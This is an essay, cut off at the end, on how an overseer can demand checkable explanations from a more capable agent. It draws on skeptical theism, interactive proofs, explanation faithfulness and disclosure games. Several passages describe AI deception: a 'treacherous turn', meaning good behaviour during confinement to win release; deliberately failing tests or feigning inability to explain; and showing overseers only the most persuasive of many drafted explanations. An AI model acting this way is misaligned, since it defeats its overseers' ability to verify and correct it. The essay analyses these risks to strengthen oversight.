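# Demanding explanations from a stronger agent to make its hidden reasons checkable

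## What is demanded of the stronger agent, and what a check must achieve

A person who plays little chess often sees no point in a master's move, but would be silly to conclude that it has none, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* remarks. Philosophers call the step from "I see no good reason" to "there probably is none" the noseeum inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. The name comes from the philosophy of religion, where the stronger party is God and the puzzling act is allowing some terrible suffering, but the inference has the same form whoever the parties are. Knowing what the stronger party wants does not make the inference sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* points out that a novice knows a grandmaster is trying to win, and still cannot tell how a given move helps. The inference is reasonable only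 if the observer would probably have noticed a good reason had there been one, a condition that Stephen Wykstra set out in 1984.

AI models are more capable than people at a growing range of tasks, as surgeons are more capable than their patients at medicine. The weaker party can ask for the stronger one's reason and check it, rather than trust it blindly or dismiss what it does. Computer scientists call the stronger agent in such an exchange the prover and the weaker overseer the verifier.

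Suppose the master answers that she can give checkmate on her next move, whatever the opponent replies. The novice would never have found this, but he can check it knowing only the rules of the game. He can set up a board, try each of the few dozen legal replies, ask her for the answer to each, and see whether the king is mated. Now suppose she answers that the move will give her a better endgame in twenty moves. That may be an excellent reason, but he has no way to test it on the board. Asking her helps him only if she gives a reason in a form he can check.

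Asking for a reason without checking it does little for the novice, because he has to take the reason on trust too. Law argues in *Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* that if God may have reasons beyond our grasp for permitting evil, he may also have reasons beyond our grasp for lying to us. Law exempts assertions that the listener can support independently. Someone who already has good grounds for thinking that Paris is the capital of France can tell that a speaker who says so is not lying. A check supplies such independent grounds, so a novice who has tried every reply can rely on the board instead of the master's word.

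### Three questions about one explanation

Someone who hears an explanation may want to know whether the claim is true, whether the reason offered for it is good, and whether the agent acted on that reason. A valid argument from true premises guarantees a true conclusion, but otherwise the answers to these three questions can easily differ.

A claim can be true even if the reasoning given for it is faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 pieces of written reasoning by language models that contained an error but reached the correct final answer. In eight of them, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, it affected only a supplementary claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't change the conclusion. In only two did the model lack a valid argument and reach the answer by luck. Most of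 these errors were therefore harmless, but the 24 cases were chosen because they contain an error, so we can't use them to estimate how common errors are. Giving the correct answer to a monitor, which checks the reasoning for mistakes, did not help it find them.

A reason can also be good without being the agent's own. Philosophers of action distinguish a normative reason, which favours an act, from a motivating reason, for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it and may be her reason. A corrupt Chancellor may introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then defends it by citing child obesity, her argument is as strong as an honest minister's, and checking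 the obesity figures will not reveal her motive.

Which question matters depends on what the overseer has to decide. A legislature voting only on this tax needs to know whether the obesity argument holds. If it is deciding whether to let her set the next ten taxes, it needs to know why she chose this one.

Research on AI models makes the same distinction. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates the validity of a model's written reasoning (whether it is sound) from its faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model relied on internally), and recommends that researchers test validity, step by step and with explicit checks where possible. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) similarly asks when a person can decide whether to accept a model's claim by checking its consequences or its supporting argument, without seeing the model's internals. Such checks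 are sensible for a claim that stands on its own, but they give the person little basis for predicting what the model will do where nobody checks.

### Certificates, completeness and soundness

The most clear-cut thing an overseer can demand is a certificate, which is evidence that a fixed, fast procedure can check without trusting whoever supplied it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes programs that take an input x and return both an output y and a witness w. A separate checker takes all three and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. For example, if a program claims that 8,051 is not prime, its witness is the pair 83 and 97, and the checker multiplies them. Multiplying is far easier than searching for the factors, and the result holds even if the program has bugs or its author is hostile. The user still has to trust the checker,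 so the paper also gives a method for proving checkers correct. Complexity theorists use certificates of this sort to define the class of problems called NP. In an interactive proof, the verifier may also ask the prover random questions before deciding.

Completeness and soundness measure how good a check is. Completeness is the chance that a true claim, honestly explained, passes. Soundness is the guarantee that a false claim rarely passes, however the prover defends it, and the chance that one does pass is the false-pass rate. By design, completeness only covers cooperative provers, while soundness must hold against every prover, including one that chooses its words to get a false claim past the check.

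Zhang and colleagues use a conference schedule as their example. A language model proposes a schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement that the schedule must meet, picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the requirement concerns a speaker whose keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and whose panel starts at 10:15, the claim fails the check whatever the model answers. If there are J requirements and the schedule violates at least one, the false claim passes a single check with probability at most 1 − 1/J.

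That is a weak test for a long list. If a schedule breaks only one of a hundred requirements, the organiser would need 299 random draws to bring the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%, which is more work than checking the whole list once. If a bad schedule were certain to break at least ten of the hundred, 29 draws would be enough. Spot checks are therefore useful mainly when a false claim would produce many errors.

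Drawing more checks improves soundness but reduces completeness, because true claims also become more likely to be rejected. Zhang and colleagues allow for a person who makes mistakes while checking, and their procedure rejects a claim after a single failed check. If an organiser carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, and the model always cites the right records, a good schedule is guaranteed only about a 75% chance of passing 29 checks.

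### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most explanations are prose rather than certificates, and the check is whether a person reading them feels convinced. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the decision. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

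Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging its quality. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model would not need the explanation, so their judgments measure its plausibility. Better decisions don't establish faithfulness either, because an explanation can be useful to an overseer while being false about the agent. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each of its answers, but highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees.

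The problem is worse with language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their explanations of themselves are plausible by default, because training on trillions of tokens of human writing rewards answers that sound human. It adds that further training on people's ratings may make the explanations less faithful. Both claims are inferred from training incentives, not measured. Faithfulness is hard to measure because, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have only indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

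An overseer who cares only whether a claim is true may not need the explanation to be faithful. But if the overseer's only check is whether the explanation feels convincing, the false-pass rate is the rate at which false claims come with convincing explanations, and a more persuasive agent will raise it.

### What a failure or a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how the two properties work. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the stronger agent has a good reason for what it did. Let g be the chance that a good reason passes the check and b the chance that a bad one does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent has a good reason is g / (g + b) after a pass and (1 − g) / ((1 − g) + (1 − b)) after a failure.

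| Good reasons that pass | Bad reasons that pass | Chance of a good reason after a pass | Chance of a good reason after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

Suppose the overseer starts with a 50% chance that the agent has a good reason. If good reasons pass the check 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, a failed check is strong evidence against the agent, lowering that chance to 10%. If good reasons are so hard to convey that only 20% of them pass, and bad ones still pass 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 47%, because a good reason would most likely have failed too. The master with her distant endgame is in this position. If the agent is fluent enough to get 80% of bad reasons through, and good ones pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 53%.

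Poor completeness, then, mostly undermines what a failed explanation shows, while poor soundness mostly undermines what a successful one shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skeptical theism states the general rule behind both, which is that an observation counts against a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is false than if it is true. If good and bad reasons fail the check equally often, a failure is no evidence. The same test applies to the noseeum inference. Looking at the master's move and seeing no point in it is a kind of check with very poor completeness.

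The table starts from even odds, which are a poor starting point for a grandmaster. A novice who begins 95% sure that the grandmaster has a good reason should still be about 68% sure after she fails the best of these three checks, so her long record of good play can outweigh an explanation he cannot follow. An agent that wants to pass will choose whichever bad reason works best, so we can infer little about it from a b of 10% measured on clumsy bad reasons.

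Evidence on how high these rates are comes from several fields. Philosophers of religion have debated whether an agent with good reasons would state them at all, and game theorists have worked out what can be inferred from its silence. Complexity theorists have proved bounds on completeness and soundness, first for exactly stated claims and then, with more difficulty, for claims that rest on human judgment. Experimenters have measured how well people tell good explanations from bad ones, and have trained models to write explanations that a weaker reader can check. Further evidence comes from practice, in mathematical proofs and in the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer.

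## Whether an agent with good reasons would explain them

In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe asked his readers to imagine a fawn dying in a forest fire. It is hard to think of anything that would justify an all-powerful, good God in letting that happen, and there are many such cases. Rowe concluded that some suffering probably has no justification, and that God therefore probably does not exist. Philosophers call an evil inscrutable if we can see nothing that would justify God in permitting it, and gratuitous if nothing in fact would. They usually read Rowe as making a noseeum inference, from the premise that some evils are inscrutable to the conclusion that some are probably gratuitous.

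In *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, Wykstra (1984) replied with a condition on such inferences, which he called CORNEA ("condition of reasonable epistemic access"). What someone sees entitles her to say "it appears that p" only if she can reasonably believe that she would probably notice a difference if p were false. A glance into a garage is enough to say that there is no car in it, but not that there is no spider. Wykstra thought the fire would look no different to us if something did justify the fawn's suffering, so he denied that we are entitled to say even that the suffering appears pointless. His reply started the position now known as skeptical theism, which holds that we are too limited to conclude that God has no reasons just because we can't find them.

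Wykstra's condition, CORNEA, is either met or not, but evidence comes in degrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 50% chance that an agent has a good reason for an act, and that he would spot such a reason 30% of the time. He fails the condition because the reason would probably have stayed hidden, but seeing none should still lower his 50% to about 41%. Now suppose the agent has good reasons either for everything it does or for nothing. Ten acts without a visible reason would lower his estimate to about 3% if each reason had a separate 30% chance of showing. But if the reasons stay hidden because the agent's mind is far beyond the observer's, they will tend to stay hidden together, and the tenth puzzling act will add little evidence to the first.

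### Infants and their parents

Wykstra uses a parent analogy to argue that we should expect God's reasons to be hidden. He suggests that God's wisdom exceeds ours roughly as much as an adult's exceeds a one-month-old infant's. The infant may dimly grasp some of his mother's purposes, but he is unlikely to grasp most of her reasons for letting him suffer pain. She cannot explain to him, for example, that a painful vaccination will give him immunity.

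In *The parent analogy*, Rutledge (2016) lays out Wykstra's later, extended version of the analogy in three steps. The better a guardian is, the more likely she is to arrange future benefits for her dependents. The more able she is, the more likely she is to bring them about. The more intelligent she is, the more likely her dependents are to miss or undervalue those benefits. For example, parents may save for a child's college education instead of buying him luxuries now. God has all three qualities to the highest degree, so we should expect many of his purposes to escape us.

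Dougherty (2012), in *Reconsidering the parent analogy*, objects that the parent analogy is the only defence skeptical theists have given for their central claim, and that it has serious flaws. In a passage that Rutledge quotes, he points out that the same three qualities also make an explanation more likely. A more benevolent being would be keener for sufferers to understand why they suffer, a wiser one would know better how to tell them, and a more powerful one would be more able to do it. A purpose also isn't obscure just because it lies far in the future, since the parents with the college fund can explain it to a ten-year-old in a sentence.

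Another of Dougherty's objections applies only to a creator. Wykstra reasons from what we know of our mental limits, but his critics had asked why a God who cared about us would give us such limits. Wykstra admitted in a footnote that his argument would not answer them. Surgeons and chess masters don't face this question, because they did not choose how much their patients and opponents can understand.

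### What a loving parent would say

Rowe had already used the parent analogy against its proponents. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Dougherty on the Parent Analogy and Skeptical Theism* (2012) illustrates his point with a four-year-old who needs chemotherapy. She can't understand oncology, but any loving parent would try to explain what she can follow. Suffering that seems pointless is also harder to bear, so a kind agent has an extra motive to explain.

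Rowe also thought that a loving parent would assure the child of her love. Rutledge treats this as a separate argument, because it starts from suffering that the child already finds inscrutable. It asks much less of the child's mind. An infant who can't understand a vaccination can still be calmed by his mother's arms. If she offers neither an explanation nor comfort, the gap in intelligence excuses only the missing explanation. (How much an agent's silence reveals also depends on what speaking would cost it, which game theorists have modelled.)

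Erik Wielenberg (2015), in *The Parent–Child Analogy and the Limits of Skeptical Theism*, developed the point about reassurance into an argument that the Christian God does not exist. His first premise is that a loving parent would never, if she could avoid it, let her children go through prolonged, intense and apparently gratuitous suffering while feeling that she had abandoned them or never existed. Christians hold that God is like a parent, but people do suffer in this way. Wielenberg makes no noseeum inference (from seeing no reason for the suffering to there being none), because his argument concerns only how things seem to the sufferer.

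Morris, in *Sleep Training, Day Care, and Swim Lessons*, answers with examples of ordinary parents. Some let a baby cry until it falls asleep, and some leave a teething toddler at daycare and go to work. A friend of Morris's in Florida has a four-year-old son who hates his swimming lessons. He called out for his mother whenever he could see her, so the instructor moved the lessons out of her sight, and she went along with it. In the previous year, 98 children had drowned in Florida. The boy almost certainly felt abandoned, and his mother could have prevented that, but nobody would say she didn't love him.

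Morris is right that Wielenberg's "never" is too strong. A parent can nearly always prevent a child's distress by giving up something else, and good parents sometimes choose not to. Wielenberg could add "unless some great good required it", but then he would have to show that no such good exists in God's case, which would again depend on the noseeum inference. A weaker argument remains, though. The boy's mother could prepare him beforehand and comfort him afterwards, and the lesson took half an hour. If loving parents usually do such things, then a long silence without warning or comfort is more likely if the parent is absent than if the parent is loving, so it is evidence of absence. Its strength depends on how often a loving parent would have to stay silent, and a swimming lesson can't show how often God would. Morris concedes that the suffering in the examples is far milder than the worst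 in the world, and that in all of them we are the adults, who can see the justification.

### Most reasons, or only many

Skeptical theists may also be claiming less than Dougherty supposes. He takes the parent analogy to support Obscurity, the thesis that if God permits evil, most of his reasons will be obscure to us. He contrasts this with Transparency, the thesis that most of them will be clear. Rutledge finds a weaker claim in Wykstra's text, that the reasons for *many* sufferings are beyond us, and calls it Obscurity Light. This claim is compatible with Transparency. If we could see the reasons in 60 cases out of 100, most would be clear, but many (40) would still be hidden. Dougherty's objection therefore does not count against Obscurity Light.

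But Rutledge thinks the weaker claim fails too. Most of the suffering he knows of, from everyday rudeness to systemic injustice, seems inscrutable to him. If the analogy leads him to expect only that many reasons are hidden, it doesn't explain why most are. A defender could correctly reply that "many" doesn't rule out "most", but then the analogy predicts hardly anything about the proportion, so finding a high one can't support it. Rutledge allows that someone who sees reasons for most of the suffering in her own life might rationally accept the analogy.

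An overseer can apply this test to any stronger agent by counting how often it fails to explain its decisions. We would expect a good doctor with difficult cases to be unable to explain roughly one decision in twenty. If she couldn't explain nineteen in twenty, we would need some account of why her decisions are so much harder to explain than other doctors' decisions.

Shields (2021), in *Representing the Parent Analogy*, tries to explain why God would withhold reasons from us. Shields agrees with Dougherty that Wykstra never explained this, and borrows John DePoe's distinction between first-order reasons, which explain one particular act, and second-order reasons, which explain a whole class of acts. A football fan who knows why coaches draw up plays, but not what a particular play is for, knows only the second-order reason. Shields proposes that God wants our friendship, and that friendship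 requires some ignorance on our part. We can know some goods only by experiencing them. Trust needs an outcome that doesn't look guaranteed. We must also be free to refuse the friendship, which might be impossible if God told us too much.

This is the right kind of answer to Rowe because it raises the chance that a good agent would be silent. It explains a lack of detail better than a lack of reassurance. A parent who says "there is a reason, and I love you" still leaves her child plenty to take on trust, and arguably gives him a basis for that trust. Shields's reasons also give no indication of how much obscurity to expect, as Shields acknowledges, so Rutledge's count can't test them.

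A human swindler would also say, "I can't tell you, because our relationship depends on your trusting me." A reason for staying silent is more credible when other people can check it. In a blinded drug trial, a doctor won't tell a patient whether she is taking the drug or a placebo, but she can read the protocol that explains why, and so can an ethics committee with no stake in the result.

Some skeptical theists say that we should have no view about how probable the world's evils are if God exists, because nobody can tell what so great a mind would do. *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* endorses Climenhaga's 2025 reply that we should then have no view about how probable God is given those evils, because by Bayes' rule the second probability depends on the first. The skeptical theists' defence therefore blocks the argument from evil only by making belief in God as unsupported as disbelief.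 The chess novice is better off because he can rely on the grandmaster's record of wins.

### An agent that may have reasons to lie

Wielenberg argued in *Skeptical Theism and Divine Lies* (2010) that even if God did explain, skeptical theists could not rely on what God told them. Law later defended this argument. Skeptical theists could not rely on reassurance either, since a comforting falsehood might serve some purpose that we can't see.

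Skeptical theists responded by narrowing their position. Michael Bergmann, for instance, claims only that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of are representative of all the goods and evils there are. This doesn't imply that God's word is worthless. Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, finds such replies plausible and gives up the claim that skeptical theism itself undermines God's word. He now bases the argument on two other premises.

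One premise is opaque theism, the view that God's mind so far exceeds ours that we generally understand little of why he acts as he does. Assuming that God exists, Wielenberg infers this from the amount of inscrutable evil. If the fawn's death were the only case we couldn't explain, we could reasonably treat it as an exception. The other premise is that the Christian God has a record of deceiving people about the future. Wielenberg's examples include Jesus telling his disciples that the end of the age would come within their generation. Christians have mostly read that passage in other ways, and someone who rejects all of Wielenberg's examples can reject the conclusion.

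The argument needs both premises, that the agent has lied before and that we can't tell why. If we understand why an agent lied, we can still believe it when we see that its old reason for lying doesn't apply. We can also rely on the record of an agent that has always told the truth, even if we never understand its reasons. We lose any way of separating its honest statements from its lies only when it has lied and we can't tell why. Wielenberg compares this to a café where the waiter has already poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons we can't understand. We would no longer be entitled to assume that our own coffee was safe, or to believe him when he said so. An overseer therefore doesn't need to fully understand a stronger agent, provided it has an honest record or she understands its motives well enough to know when it would lie.

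Wielenberg's argument produces an undercutting defeater, which removes the support that someone's word would have given a claim but is not evidence that the claim is false. Any other support for the claim remains, so the argument does not affect a check that requires no trust, such as multiplying 83 by 97.

This escape works only if the checking procedure and the records it draws on come from somewhere other than the agent. Otherwise the overseer has the same reason to doubt them. Statements that pass the check can still mislead by what they leave out. An engineer might prove nine true things about a bridge and not mention the cracked pier, so the overseer has to choose what to ask about. Promises and statements of intention also seldom come with proof that can be checked. Wielenberg's argument is about such claims, above all the promise that those who believe in Christ will have eternal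 life, which no living person can check. An overseer who needs an answer about the future can look for a part of it that is checkable now. If she finds none, she has to rely on the agent's past record.

### From God to AI

An agent's record is weaker evidence if the agent knows someone is keeping it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made this a central worry about advanced AI. Critics of his warnings had proposed keeping an AI in a sealed simulated environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many trials. Bostrom replied that a hostile AI would also behave well if it were intelligent enough to see that this would get it released. It would show its real aims only once nobody could stop it, a change he called the treacherous turn.

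Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, argues that Bostrom and the skeptical theists reason in the same way. Both refuse to infer what an agent's conduct is really like from how it seems, on the grounds that the observers are limited and the agent may be planning much further ahead. The theists apply this reasoning to apparent evil, and Bostrom applies it to apparent kindness. Wykstra's condition applies equally to the AI case. Good behaviour in the sealed environment entitles us to call the AI safe only if an unsafe one would probably have behaved differently.

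Danaher sees two ways to take this, without choosing between them. The first is to treat it as a reductio of Bostrom's view. Bostrom allows that an AI could fail hard tests on purpose to hide its abilities, and adjust its thinking if it suspected programmers were monitoring it. In that case, Danaher says, even IBM's quiz-playing Watson or Google's self-driving car might already have been biding its time. He likens such suspicion to David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove there will be another, which everyone sensibly ignores in daily life. The second is to accept Bostrom's reasoning and conclude that he isn't worried enough, in which case we should shut down AI research altogether. Danaher gives one reason for being more sceptical about an AI than about God. Believers think God made everything, so everything we observe is some evidence of his intentions, whereas our only evidence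 of an AI's intentions would be its conduct in an artificial setting.

The comparison with Hume is weak because a hostile AI that could profit from our confidence would have a motive to earn it, while the sun has no motive to make us expect it to rise. But the possibility of deception doesn't make tests worthless, because some are much harder to fake than others. An AI can tell us what we want to hear about its intentions, but those intentions don't affect whether a mathematical proof it gives us is valid.

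*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025), an article in *Religious Studies*, argues that asking a more capable AI to work out God's reasons for us would not solve the problem of evil. An AI powerful enough to tell us whether the world contains gratuitous evil would probably be as opaque to us as the world is, so both God and the AI would be alien intelligences. The article also claims that the evils can be defeated only if we gain a "relational understanding" of God's reasons for allowing them, which we and our descendants could probably never have. The point about opacity is persuasive if the AI can only report its verdict. Its own workings would matter much less if it could break its answer into steps we could check, but nobody knows how to do that for a question about the purposes of the universe.

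### Novices, experts and the price of public reasons

People often rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, but they have some basis for choosing which ones to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't assess either one's technical claims. The novice can still notice whether one expert answers objections that the other dodges. He can also find out which other experts agree with each, what credentials each has, whether either stands to gain, and how often each has been right before.

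Goldman treats these signs as limited evidence. A polished debater can seem better informed than she is, so judging experts by their performance has some of the weakness of judging an explanation by how convincing it feels. The number of experts who agree can also mislead. If a guru's followers would believe whatever he said, their agreement adds no evidence, so the novice needs experts who reached their opinions at least partly independently. A track record is often the best sign, because the novice may later be able to check a claim that is beyond him today. He can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but he can see whether the eclipse happens when she predicted. Her record is then evidence of her competence, but it is weaker evidence of her honesty if she would lie only when it mattered.

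We could avoid relying on such signs by insisting that experts justify everything they do to the public. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that this would make them worse at their work. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that transparency pushes people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks the effect is worse than that, because it can also change what experts do. Many of an expert's reasons can be understood only by someone with her training, so if she must always give reasons that outsiders accept, she may stop acting on the others. Suppose a chess master could play only moves she could justify to a beginner. She would still take undefended pieces and play short forced checkmates, but she would give up a move that improves her endgame twenty moves later. She would play worse even though all her explanations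 were honest. Researchers who train AI models to give checkable answers have measured a similar loss of performance. Nguyen makes a similar argument about communities, whose members may share an understanding that they can't easily explain to outsiders.

Nguyen grants that transparency roots out corruption and bias, and he thinks we need both transparency and trust even though they conflict. The case for accountability starts from the fact that an outsider can't tell an expert's subtle judgment from prejudice or self-interest. An expert who has a feel for which applicants will do well and one who prefers people like himself can both say they can't put their reasons into words. The expert may not know which of the two he is. If we excused everyone whose reasons were hard to state, we would also excuse the biased and self-interested experts we most need to catch.

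An expert can also explain her reasons to her peers instead of the general public. A surgeon can explain an operation to other surgeons, while her patients use Goldman's signs to judge whether those surgeons are independent of her. This lets her use more of her expertise. However, it fails if the whole profession shares a bias, and it is unavailable when the stronger agent has no peers whom the overseer trusts.

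How much skill we should give up for reasons we can follow depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how soon we would notice it. We can let the chess master play her endgame move unexplained, because the result will show whether she was right and the most she can lose is a game. When a mistake would be irreversible, or we would notice it only after many more like it, it can be better to take a second-best action whose reasons we can check.

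## Game theory on what withholding an explanation reveals

Rowe expected God to explain because a loving parent would, but economists expect explanations even from agents that care only about what others think of them. A firm with an excellent product wants its customers to know it is excellent, so it will show them proof if it has any. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) worked out what customers can conclude about a firm that shows them nothing, a result economists call unravelling.

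### How silence comes to mark the worst reason

Suppose a stronger agent has acted for a reason that deserves a grade from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), with each grade equally likely. The agent knows the grade and wants the overseer's estimate of it to be as high as possible. It can prove the grade without effort or expense, or it can say nothing, but it can't lie.

If no agent spoke, the overseer would assume a silent agent's reason was a 3, the average of the five grades. Agents with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by speaking. Once they do, the silent agents have grades 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so an agent with a 3 also gains by speaking. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an agent with a 2 speaks. Only an agent with a 1 gains nothing by speaking, so the overseer can conclude that any silent agent has a reason of the lowest grade.

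The same argument works for any number of grades. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain in *From Design to Disclosure* that any group of different types that all stay silent contains one that would rather separate itself from the rest.

Under these conditions the noseeum inference meets Wykstra's condition, because an agent with a good reason would have shown it to the overseer. This holds even if she isn't clever enough to find the reason herself and the agent isn't kind.

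### Agents that cannot explain

The argument assumes that the agent could prove its grade and that the overseer knows this. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye studied what happens when some firms have no evidence and can't prove that they have none.

Suppose the grades are the same five, but half of the agents at every grade can't convey their reasons in any form the overseer could check. These agents are silent whatever their grade, and their average grade is 3. If the other agents with grades 1 and 2 also stay silent, the average grade among all silent agents is (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2), or about 2.57. An agent that can prove it has a 3 still speaks. An agent with a 2 does better by staying silent, because the overseer can't distinguish it from the agents that can't explain themselves, so unravelling stops there.

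This corresponds formally to a capability gap between the agent and the overseer. The wider the gap, the more of its reasons the agent will be unable to convey, and the less the overseer can infer from its silence.

| Agents that cannot explain | Other agents that stay silent | Average grade of silent agents | Chance that a silent agent could have explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grade 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
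| 10% | Grade 1 | 1.71 | 64% |
| 50% | Grades 1 and 2 | 2.57 | 29% |
| 90% | Grades 1 and 2 | 2.94 | 4% |

In the last row, silence lowers the overseer's estimate only from 3 to 2.94. Wykstra's infant would be in roughly this position.

The table assumes that good and bad reasons are equally hard to convey, but the best reasons may be the hardest, like the chess master's plan for a distant endgame. Suppose that agents with grade-5 reasons can never explain them and all other agents can. Agents with grades 3 and 4 will speak, and the silent ones will have grades 1, 2 and 5, which average 2.67. The overseer will then treat the best agents worse than the mediocre ones. An agent that can choose its action would do better to pick one with a grade-4 reason it can explain, which is the distortion Nguyen feared among experts.

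*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives each agent a private cost of explaining, c, which is infinite if the agent can't explain. An agent with grade x stays silent when x − c < V, where V is the value the overseer puts on silence. V must therefore equal the average grade of the agents that stay silent. If c is zero for half of the agents and infinite for the rest, V is the 2.57 above. The formula also allows the cost to depend on the grade, as in the endgame example.

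An agent gains if the overseer underestimates how much it could explain. Rappoport (2025) proves a general version of this in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver (the overseer's role), she is more sceptical of whatever the other party shows her if she believes it holds more evidence. As an illustration, Rappoport cites a finding that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

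A capable AI model might therefore pretend to be bad at explaining itself. An overseer could test its ability by asking it to explain decisions whose reasons she already knows, but the model might fail on purpose, as Bostrom warned.

### What an explanation costs the agent

If explaining lowers every agent's payoff by 0.4 of a grade, everyone above the lowest grade still explains, because even an agent with a 2 gets 1.6 by explaining and only 1.5 by staying silent with the 1s. If explaining lowers payoffs by more than 2.5 grades, nobody explains, because even an agent with a 5 would get less than the 3 it gets when everyone stays silent.

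Between these extremes, the outcome can depend on what the overseer expects. Suppose speaking lowers the agent's payoff by 1.25, so an agent with a 3 gets 1.75 by speaking. If the overseer thinks that only 1s and 2s stay silent, silence is worth 1.5 and the agent speaks. If she thinks that 3s stay silent too, silence is worth 2 and the agent stays silent, so either belief is self-fulfilling.

Bertomeu and colleagues stress that positive costs don't by themselves prevent full disclosure, contrary to a common claim in their field. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a case where any positive cost does prevent it. Agents differ in how old their information is, and each extra day matters less as the information ages. The gain from proving that one's information is slightly fresher than the stalest eventually falls below any fixed cost,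 so the agents with the oldest information don't disclose it. A small cost is therefore most likely to prevent full disclosure where neighbouring grades of information are nearly equal in value.

Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to company managers' earnings forecasts. The managers disclosed many negative surprises, which classical models without random costs rule out. The estimated disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely, so investors can't easily tell whether a firm is silent because it has bad news or because its disclosure costs are high.

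### What the agent expects the overseer to do

Unravelling also requires the agent to know what the overseer would count as a good reason. Suppose she grades five possible reasons from 1 to 5, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to rank them in one order or the reverse. Every reason then has an expected grade of 3, the same grade that silence earns. The agent gains nothing by speaking, so the overseer can't infer anything from its silence. A politician with a divisive reason for a policy may be in this position when she doesn't know her audience's views.

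Even if the agent knows what the overseer wants, it may prefer to leave her uninformed. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, give the example of a centrist politician who is running for re-election and knows whether left-wing or right-wing policies would serve a voter better. The voter will elect the challenger from the better side if she learns which it is, but otherwise she will keep the centrist as a safe second best. The politician therefore prefers silence in both cases, so the voter can't infer from it which policies would serve her better.

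There are also equilibria in which the voter learns the truth because she treats silence as a sign of one particular case. If she hears nothing, she elects that side's challenger. Gieczewski and Titova reject these equilibria as implausible, since the politician has the same motive for silence in both cases. An overseer who assumes the worst when an agent is silent needs some grounds for thinking that an agent with a good reason would have wanted to give it.

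An agent with a good reason won't want to reveal it if the overseer then takes away whatever the reason was worth. Ali and colleagues describe a buyer who could prove to a seller how much she values a product. The seller would then charge her exactly that much, leaving her no gain from the purchase, so she may prefer to reveal less or nothing. An overseer who wants explanations has to leave the agent better off for having given a good one.

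### Partial proof and chosen ignorance

Many checks can prove only part of what the agent knows. Suppose reasons are rated from 1 to 5, and the only available proof shows whether a reason is at least a 3. Agents with a 3, 4 or 5 will all show it, and the overseer can't tell them apart. Agents with a 1 or 2 will all stay silent, and unravelling stops after one step.

The agent may also be able to choose what it learns. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) models a sender who can secretly investigate a yes-or-no question at no cost and then reports to a receiver. As long as she can prove something that would improve on the receiver's initial opinion, she reveals everything she has found out, even if her claims are only partly verifiable. She still influences the receiver by choosing what not to learn. For example, a drug company might test whether its drug works but avoid studying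 a suspected side effect, so that it has no bad result to hide.

In Escudé's model, the receiver does best when the sender can prove only conclusive good news. Partial evidence is then worthless to the sender, so she investigates fully and reports what she finds. This arrangement is harder to set up where conclusive proof is difficult to obtain or doesn't exist.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies an expert who runs one experiment in public and may be able to run more afterwards, disclosing to a receiver only the results that help. The expert's inability to promise full disclosure matters only if the receiver doesn't know how many more experiments the expert could run. This is a serious problem with AI models, which can draft a hundred explanations and show the overseer the best one. She should discount that explanation if she knows how many were drafted, but she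 seldom will.

### Statements that nobody can check

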